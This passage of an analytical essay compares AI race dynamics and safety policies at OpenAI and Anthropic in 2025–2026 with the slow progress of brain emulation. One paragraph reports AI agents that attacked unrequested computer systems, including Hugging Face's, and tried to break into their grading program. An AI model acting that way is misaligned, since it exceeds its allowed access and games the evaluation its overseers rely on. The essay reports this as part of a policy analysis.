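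But the comparison is between one model from 2023 and several from 2025, and competition wasn't the only thing that had changed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. A small update probably needs less testing than GPT-4 did, and automated tests can finish overnight what used to take people weeks. But they cover only problems that somebody has already thought of, and the complaints came from people close to the work. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to the same framework.

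In July 2025, however, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, a week before its planned release. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. It was the second postponement that summer. A company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so it has more reason to be careful with this kind of release, whatever its rivals are doing.

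### Rules that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies are better evidence of how they think about competition, because some mention it openly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. It allows the company to lower these requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

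This makes some sense for misuse. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and OpenAI's stop 95%. Anyone determined to build a weapon will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stronger safeguards prevent very little additional misuse.

The reasoning is much weaker for AI that escapes its developers' control, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger to the first. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is nearly 10%. The clause covers all the framework's main categories, including AI that speeds up AI research, so much depends on how honestly OpenAI would judge the effect on overall risk. The promise to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival is weak protection by itself. If the rival's safeguards stopped 60% of attempts, safeguards that stopped 61% would satisfy it.

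The clause permits OpenAI to lower safeguards but doesn't show that it ever has. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did withdraw a commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original pledge, made in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to Firstpost, the company attributed its decision to drop the pledge to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive, quoted by Semafor, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

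Competition only partly explained the change. When Anthropic (2026) announced it, the company also wrote that its tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

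Rapid model releases can also waste safety work. Researchers spend just as many hours on a trial, but by the time it ends, the model they tested is out of date. If a trial takes twelve months and a company replaces its best model every four, the tested model is three models behind when the trial ends.

Anthropic's main argument was that a careful developer who stopped alone could make the world less safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says that in that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation. It replaced the pledge with plans that it means to carry out whatever others do, and further commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are keeping to them too.

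On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the abandoned pledge. The statement drew over 1,000 signatures within a week, from accelerationists as well as safety researchers. The signatures show widespread distrust of the company among people who agree on little else, but they don't show whether it was doing less safety work than before.

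Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the company's approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that a careful company can raise its competitors' standards, but he acknowledged "a real tension": this works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He said Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission.

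### Slowing down in the middle of a race

If competition were all that mattered, no leading company would ever stop voluntarily. In 2026 two of them did, at least partly.

OpenAI was the first to pause training, after a group of its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program grading them. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause in August, along with new security measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify across all the leading companies, and he thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

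In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying them to learn how to control later models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers, and believed that even one or two more years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

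If that is right, a month of safety research just before AI becomes dangerous may achieve more than a year of it much earlier. An early race might then do little harm, or even help by giving researchers realistic models to study sooner, provided that somebody slows down near the end. But the companies that would have to slow down are the ones that won the early race.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that the man calling for a slower race ran the company in the lead.

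On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

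*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the delay as one of several measures. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on AI's abilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, having already moved dozens. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all".

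### Six weeks or three days?

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into their model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% of the six weeks, although the team thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Most of the delay disappears because research continues in the meantime. Engineers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the training run starts late but from a better design. Amodei's "far from all" and Lifland's 2 to 3 days do not necessarily conflict. Amodei was writing about the next model, which could well be several weeks late. Lifland's figure is for more dangerous systems further ahead, and by then later work may have made up most of the delay.

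A wait that applies to every new model causes a longer total delay, because the lost time adds up from one generation to the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures Project model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median or modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
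| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
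| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they come from one model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the distributions behind the medians are wide. Even the longest wait in the table gains less than half a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

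The training delay may be the least important thing Anthropic did, though, when measured in researcher-years. Suppose 1,000 people in the industry work on safety. Three extra days give them about 8 more researcher-years before the danger arrives. Moving 100 people into safety work for a year adds 100 researcher-years, or 50 if the newcomers are half as productive as experienced colleagues. The move also takes those people away from making AI more powerful, an effect that Lifland's figure for the training delay doesn't include.

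Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where it also warned that safety measures might slow it down against competitors and affect its revenue. False statements to investors in a prospectus can be illegal, so an invented delay is unlikely, but outsiders still can't tell how much of the six weeks the company would have spent on other work.

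Another commenter explained why a worried company might slow down but refuse to stop. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80% chance that things go well if they build powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If stopping only gives the rival the lead, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument is valid, but every company can make it. If five companies each believe they are the safest, none of them stops, and at least four are wrong. A general slowdown avoids this problem because it doesn't give anyone the lead, which is why Amodei could call for one while continuing to train models.

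### What competition has added

Competition has also produced safety work. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own in 2023, and that these voluntary policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei says recruiting is one way this happens. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations.

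Anthropic has a stake in this account, and its example wasn't the only influence. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But the frameworks exist, and some now have legal force. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that since January 2026 California has required developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and that New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Such laws make it harder for a company to hide the results of careless testing, but they don't set a minimum testing time, so a company in a hurry can still shorten its tests.

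Some of the money the race brings in also funds safety research. A company that earns more can hire more safety researchers even while their share of the staff falls. For example, a company with 1,000 technical staff and 10% of them on safety has 100 safety researchers. If it grows to 4,000 staff with 5% on safety, it has 200. But if the growth also brings dangerous AI forward from ten years away to four, the total safety work done before it arrives falls from 1,000 researcher-years (100 people for ten years) to 800 (200 people for four). Whether competition has reduced safety work overall therefore depends on how much sooner it will bring dangerous AI, which is much harder to observe than staff numbers.

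AI agents could shorten the time safety research takes by doing it themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. A safety team with thousands of such agents could do far more in a month than a safety team could a few years ago.

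Researchers already knew how to measure the failures in that experiment. Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

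The weakness matters because agents speed up dangerous work too. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Like Bostrom's emulations, agents improve the odds only if they speed up safety work more than the work that makes AI more capable. If some of either kind of work still needs people, the speed-up is

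speed-up = 1 / (share people must do + share agents do ÷ agents' speed)

Suppose agents work ten times as fast as people. If people still have to do 20% of safety research because it takes judgement that agents lack, safety research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If people have to do only 5% of the research that makes AI more capable, because its results are easier to score, that research goes about 6.9 times as fast. Safety researchers then do much more each month, but only about half as much before AI reaches a given level as they would have done without agents. The percentages are invented, but whether agents increase or reduce the amount of safety work done by that point depends only on which kind of research they can take over more completely.

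### No company without rivals

It is hard to say how much of this is due to competition, because every leading AI company has had close rivals since at least 2023 and nobody knows how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved without them. A monopolist might have tested each of GPT-4's successors for six months, or it might have tested them less because no competitor could offer worried employees a job or worried customers a safer product.

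Comparing a company with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the models, the tests and the political climate changed too. If companies published how many days they tested each model, researchers could compare releases that came just before or after a rival's with releases in quieter months. Shorter tests only around rivals' releases would point to competition, while equally short tests in quieter months would point to automation or smaller updates.

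Role-playing exercises also lack a case without competition to compare against. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game in which people play the leaders of governments and AI companies. The facilitators repeatedly saw races destabilise the game's world, but the game always includes rivals.

### Racing a rival who isn't there

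Believing that it has a rival can be enough to make a company or government cut corners on safety. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from those of the race itself and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can make countries distrust one another and fear that caution will make them lose, even when no rival is close behind.

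Bostrom had cited the Allies' mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb as an example. In 1942 the German army gave up hope of building one in time to affect the war. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done, but the Manhattan Project carried on. By then it had factories, a huge staff and other possible uses for the weapon, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, left because the original reason for the project had gone. The American missile build-up also continued after the fear that prompted it had gone. Correcting a mistake about a rival may do little good once a race has momentum of its own.

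AI companies have real rivals, although Anthropic gave up its pledge over a situation that it admitted hadn't arisen. The rivals that worried OpenAI and Anthropic in these policies were all other AI developers, and neither company cited progress in brain emulation as a reason to hurry. Campaigners for emulation could give them such a reason by presenting it as a way to beat AI. A company that believed in the threat might speed up long before anyone had emulated even a mouse brain.

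## 2025–2026: How far emulation is behind

By December 2026, nobody had emulated the brain of a fruit fly, let alone that of a mouse. The best models of insect brains reproduced a few simple behaviours. Meanwhile, AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days.

### What researchers can record, map and model

Zanichelli and colleagues divide emulation into three capabilities: recording neural activity in living animals, mapping the wiring of dead brains, and building models that fit both. The table combines their assessment with Schons's estimates of the share of neurons that anyone has recorded at once.

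| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once | Wiring map | What the leading models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 50% | Complete, for several worms | Crawl in a zigzag towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 80% | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | Hold position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 1% | Complete for both sexes | Respond to sugar and to touch on the antennae |
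| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce activity in a small piece of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Almost none | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Run 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Recording neurons is hard even in small brains. The worm has the fewest neurons, but its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, so the cells are hard to follow. A fly's brain is full of air tubes that scatter light. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, but recordings of most of the brain capture only about one image a second, too slow to separate a neuron's electrical pulses.

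In mice, microscopes can record about a million neurons twice a second, or 2 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times as many. Recording capacity has grown about a thousandfold in forty years, and at that pace a 7,000-fold increase would take half a century. Light also scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. Schons thinks whole-brain recording in mice may not arrive until late this century, if it ever does.

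Mapping has no such physical limit, because dead tissue can stay under a microscope for as long as necessary. The main problem is labour. The human sample in the table, which came from an epilepsy operation, contains about 16,000 cells. When it was released, people had fully corrected only 104 of them, and each had taken an expert more than three and a half hours. At that rate, correcting all the neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million person-years.

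A mammal's wiring map will therefore probably be ready long before anyone can record its whole brain. To emulate the brain without that recording, modellers would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody has shown that this is possible. In one worm experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the wiring map, partly because some travelled outside the synapses.

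The zebrafish may be the best animal for learning the rules that relate a brain's wiring to its activity. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, then scanned the same animal's brain. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that Google has released a preliminary data set with both activity and wiring from a single larva. If a model built from the wiring can predict that fish's activity, modellers will have some reason to trust the same method in animals they can't record completely.

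### Predicting a brain without copying one

A model can predict brain activity well without being an emulation. Stanford's Digital Brain Project aims to predict brain activity without copying any individual brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier neural network of this kind, which Wang and colleagues trained on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network then predicted how the neurons would respond to new images. It used no wiring map, and it worked better when eight mice shared one central network than when each mouse had its own. Pooling data from several animals is a sensible way to learn how mice see, but an emulation has to preserve whatever makes one brain different from another.

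Simulating the right number of neurons isn't enough either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model of a team member's brain, with all 86 billion neurons, on about 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, it ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The project tested the computers more than it tested a theory of that brain, because the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, perhaps a tenth of the real number.

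### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly best shows how far a modeller can get with only a wiring map. In October 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a map of one adult female's brain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The map includes over 50 million synapses, and correcting the software's mistakes took about 33 person-years. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 139,255 neurons for the completed version and 127,978 for an earlier one. The cells missing from the earlier version were mainly light-sensing.

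Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They used a very simple kind of neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage V rises or falls with the signals it receives and otherwise leaks back to a resting level. In outline,

τ × dV/dt = (resting level − V) + input

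where τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to its partners and V resets. The strength of the connection from neuron A to neuron B is

w = W × (number of synapses from A to B) × (+1 if A excites, −1 if A inhibits)

The number W, which represents the strength of a single synapse, is the same throughout the brain.

| Part of the model | Where it came from |
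|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Copied from the map of one fly |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits others | Inferred by software from microscope images |
| How fast voltages change | Taken from earlier studies of flies |
| Strength of one synapse, W | Fitted to a known feeding response |
| Activity when nothing is happening | Assumed to be zero |
| Direct electrical links, most slow chemical signals, plasticity | Left out |

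To set W, the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second. They chose the value that made one motor neuron, which helps extend the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then tested the model on feeding and antenna cleaning. They compared its activity with recordings, switched off neurons in the model and in real flies, and used light to activate neurons that the model predicted would trigger a behaviour. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also led to a new hypothesis that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding.

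This is good evidence that wiring explains much of what these two circuits do, because nobody could make 164 separate predictions correct by adjusting one number. But both circuits were already well understood, and both lead fairly directly from a sensation to a movement. The result is much weaker evidence that wiring explains courtship, navigation or sleep, which depend more on the fly's internal state and its past.

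The model also can't learn. After a female rejects a male fly, he remembers it and behaves differently, so something in his brain must stay changed after the encounter. In the model, every connection strength w is fixed. Only the voltages and the signals in transit change, and they fade within a fraction of a second unless activity keeps circulating. Once this activity stops, the model responds to the same input as it did before.

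To learn, the model would need the rules of plasticity, which govern how each w changes with experience. The map doesn't contain these rules because it shows one dead fly at one moment. If learning changed the number of the fly's synapses, the map may contain traces of what the fly had learned, but the model can't add to them.

### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, had warned the Oxford workshop in 2023 about the cost of connecting processors. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the fly "a real uploaded animal".

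Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which appeared two days later, was more modest. The company had connected existing parts, namely Shiu's brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. These run in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. For example, a leg touches sugar or dust gathers on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
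2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two control steering, one controls forward speed, and others control grooming and feeding.
4. Software controllers turn those commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The brain model produces a command like "forward" or "left", and a controller that had already learned to imitate walking flies moves the six legs. Eon's engineers set the link between the command neurons' activity and the movements partly by hand. A real fly has over 1,000 of these neurons, and they work in groups. Eon acknowledged that the activity in the visual system, which is prominent in the video, was "decorative" and had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

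Andregg wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". The figure appears to be the score of the 2024 brain model, which had no body. Eon's technical account doesn't report a comparable test of the complete virtual fly.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole brain: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, because the body can already do all three. Although the Carboncopies foundation exists to promote emulation, its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* also criticised the announcement.

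In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fly body the wiring of a roundworm, an animal with no legs. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one. Only the added network learned, and the researchers thought a randomly wired "brain" would have worked equally well.

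The experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model contributes nothing, because Eon put its fly together differently. A better test would be to scramble the wiring and see what the fly can no longer do. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said it was unclear whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

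One of the gaps in Eon's fly is now easier to fill. The 2024 map covered the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which helps turn commands into movements. In September 2026, researchers from Janelia, Google and elsewhere published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Modellers can now follow signals from the eyes and antennae to the neurons that drive the muscles. That may matter a good deal, because another map of a fly's whole nervous system, covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour.

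### Schons's dates and prices

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if neighbouring fields are counted. In November 2026, Anthropic was moving about 100 technical employees to safety and security, equal to about a fifth of the lower estimate.

In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimated what brain emulation research might achieve with much more money. An accurate model of a fly or a larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, for around $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons called these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer.

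The human budget depends on mapping becoming far cheaper. Correcting the map of one rodent neuron costs about $1,000. A project that spent $30 billion on mapping alone would have about 35 cents for each human neuron. Since the 1980s, the full cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold, from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for small animals. Getting from $1,000 to 35 cents would require a nearly 3,000-fold drop.

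Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. It would not have any particular person's memories or character, so the kind of emulation that most of the safety arguments depend on would come later than the late 2040s.

### The gap in years

AI has advanced much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR reported that AI's "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026 for the best public models on newer and harder tasks. The number of neurons that microscopes can record at once would have doubled about once over those twenty months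 at its long-run rate.

If METR's trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) in autumn 2027, and a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so this isn't a forecast of AGI, but the AI Futures Project does forecast something close to it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

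Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. The next table uses 2048 as Schons's date for a human emulation.

| AI milestone | Year | Gap if emulation arrives in 2048 | Gap if it is 20 years late | Gap if it is 50 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
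| AI replaces the best AI researchers (AI Futures Project) | 2027 | 21 years | 41 years | 71 years |
| AI completes year-long software tasks half the time (METR's trend, extended) | 2028 | 20 years | 40 years | 70 years |
| Full automation (Erdil's median) | 2040 | 8 years | 28 years | 58 years |

The 2014 forecasts put AI 26 years away and emulation 50, so the gap in years has hardly changed. But emulation could then have caught up by developing about twice as fast as forecast. On the AI Futures Project's dates, it would now have to develop more than twenty times as fast. On Erdil's date, about 1.6 times as fast would be enough, so someone who agrees with Erdil can reasonably regard the race as no more lopsided than it was in 2014.

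Erdil's median also leaves a fair chance that AI takes longer. If full automation had the same chance of arriving every year, with even odds by 2040, the chance that it hadn't arrived would be 34% by 2048, about 13% by 2068 and 3% by 2098. These figures are rough because Erdil's forecast doesn't spread the chances evenly. It includes about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

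The forecasts also imply different amounts of practice with emulating animals. On Erdil's median date for full automation, researchers might already have emulated a fly and perhaps a mouse, and could have learned something from them about checking a copy. On the AI Futures Project's dates, full automation would come before researchers had emulated even a fly.

### Could AI speed up emulation?

AI has already made mapping cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the map by hand another $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons and cuts the human work about 80-fold. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, the corrections would cost roughly $90–260 million, and the total would fall from at least $7 billion to $290–560 million.

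But the same program doesn't speed up the microscopes. In Wellcome's plan, 20 of them would run continuously for about five years. A project could buy more, but it would also need people who know how to prepare the tissue. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Tissue takes time to fix, swell and stain, and some of the techniques take years of practice to learn.

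Recording takes time too. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that trained neural networks on the brain activity of 284 worms. The best network could predict activity for about 20 time steps, or 14 seconds. The project's researchers estimated, from how quickly errors fell as the data grew, that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Software can make better use of each recording, and robots could handle more worms at once, but researchers would still have to collect the data.

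If human emulation is 22 years away and AI makes half the work ten times as fast, the remaining time falls to about 12 years. Emulation would then arrive in 2038, slightly before Erdil's median. If AI did three-quarters of the work instantly, the rest would still take five and a half years, and emulation would arrive in about 2032, well after the AI Futures Project's date.

The 2038 result is less hopeful than it seems. An AI that could take over half of neuroscience would probably be close to automating most other research, including AI research, so Erdil's date would come sooner too. Narrow tools such as PATHFINDER, which only traces neurons, are the exception because they bring emulation closer without speeding up general AI much. Schons's dates already assume that such tools will soon do nearly all the correcting. To arrive any earlier, emulation would need similar tools for the slower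 parts of the work, above all for inferring what a neuron does from how it looks.

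## 2023–2026: Whether emulation research speeds up AI instead

A program that could infer what a neuron does from how it looks would bring emulation closer. AI developers could use it too, without having to copy a whole person. Bostrom had thought it debatable how closely emulation and brain-inspired AI were linked. A 2026 essay on an online forum argued that the link is strong enough to make emulation research harmful until it has almost completely succeeded.

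### Harmful until nearly finished

The essay does not object to emulations themselves. A true human emulation would still think and learn like a person after months of running. It might make itself smarter and then stop anyone from building a deadly AI. It could also damage its own values in the process, or power could corrupt it. But the essay argues that AGI would most likely wipe out humanity, so these risks seem worth taking.

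The danger that emulation research will speed up AI comes before anyone can emulate a whole brain. Researchers will learn about brains piecemeal, because some parts are much easier to study than others. They can record electrical pulses more easily than changes in gene activity, for example, and reach the brain's surface more easily than its depths. For years they will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains powerful, but not a whole person. A project could avoid this by spending 95% of its time building a scanner, with no data, and then getting all the data at once, but research rarely happens that way.

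A partial emulation that can't do much means the project is still far from its goal. AI developers will want one that can do a lot, and they are better equipped than emulation researchers to turn pieces of intelligence into working systems. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would do harm, and that a project is far more likely to end up in that range than above it.

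Whether this makes the research a bad bet depends partly on how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a finished emulation would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, while a project that stalled partway would raise it by 2. The project would then be worthwhile if its chance of finishing were above about 9% (2 ÷ 22). If stalling raised the risk by 5 points, the chance would have to be above 20%. These numbers are invented, but someone who thinks a human emulation is very unlikely could agree with the author even if they expected a stalled project to do fairly little harm.

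In the comments, one reader suggested working up through flies, mice and small primates, and thought an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran. The author was more worried about what other people might do with the mouse, such as enlarging its cortex many times over and training the result. The reader also thought leaks hardly mattered, since AI companies were improving their systems without help from brain research. The author answered that an emulation can rescue humanity only if it has some ability that AI lacks, and in that case researchers would have that ability running on a computer before they finished the emulation.

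This is a good reply to plans in which an emulation outthinks everyone's AI. It is weaker against Salamon's plan to use emulations as supervisors, who would be useful mainly for their motives and their speed. An emulation could be easier to trust than an AI even if it had no abilities the AI lacked. But a supervisor has to understand what it supervises, so its abilities can't lag too far behind the AI's.

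### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Modellers can't record everything in a human brain, so they would have to use trained programs to infer the rest. The essay's author thinks this weakens the main reason for wanting an emulation. Training finds something that works, but it may not be what the brain does. If modellers can't discover how a neuron changes over hours, they might train a network to supply changes that keep the emulation performing well. The result could behave just like the original person for thirty seconds, then become less like them as its inhuman way of learning took effect. Programmers can also measure usefulness much more easily than decency. Each trained part would therefore make the emulation more capable without making it much more human, and would show AI companies how to do the same.

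The objection is strongest for the rules of learning, which nobody can yet observe directly, and weaker where researchers can check the inferred values. In slices of mouse cortex, for instance, they have found that a synapse's size predicts its strength, so they can compare a program's estimates with real measurements.

A project could leave out learning and model only the brain's fast electrical signals. AI developers would gain little from this work, but the emulated person couldn't form new memories or concepts. The author thinks an emulated person who lasts a minute would be about as useful as modern language models, which already exist.

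One reader hoped to get around this by running many short-lived copies that would pass tasks and notes to one another, trusting each other because they were all the same person. The author replied that someone with thirty seconds to think can't tell good work from bad on a hard problem. Asked for the minimum time a copy would need to stay faithful, the author was still quite sceptical of half an hour, found five to ten hours just about plausible, and thought a month would probably be enough. But a copy that stays faithful for months needs nearly everything a permanent one does, including realistic learning, and the author guessed that the two would be about equally hard to make.

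### Secrecy, and copying without understanding

An emulation project could try to keep its results secret to stop AI developers from using them. The author considers this implausible for work that would take many years. Researchers would have to withhold every useful method until the end. People change jobs and take their skills with them, and even the news that something is possible helps others do it.

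Another plan is to "copy only", without trying to understand how the brain works. A team with a scanner that recorded every atom could in principle simulate the whole brain atom by atom and, if that failed, close down and publish nothing. In practice, the team would first have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and any method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

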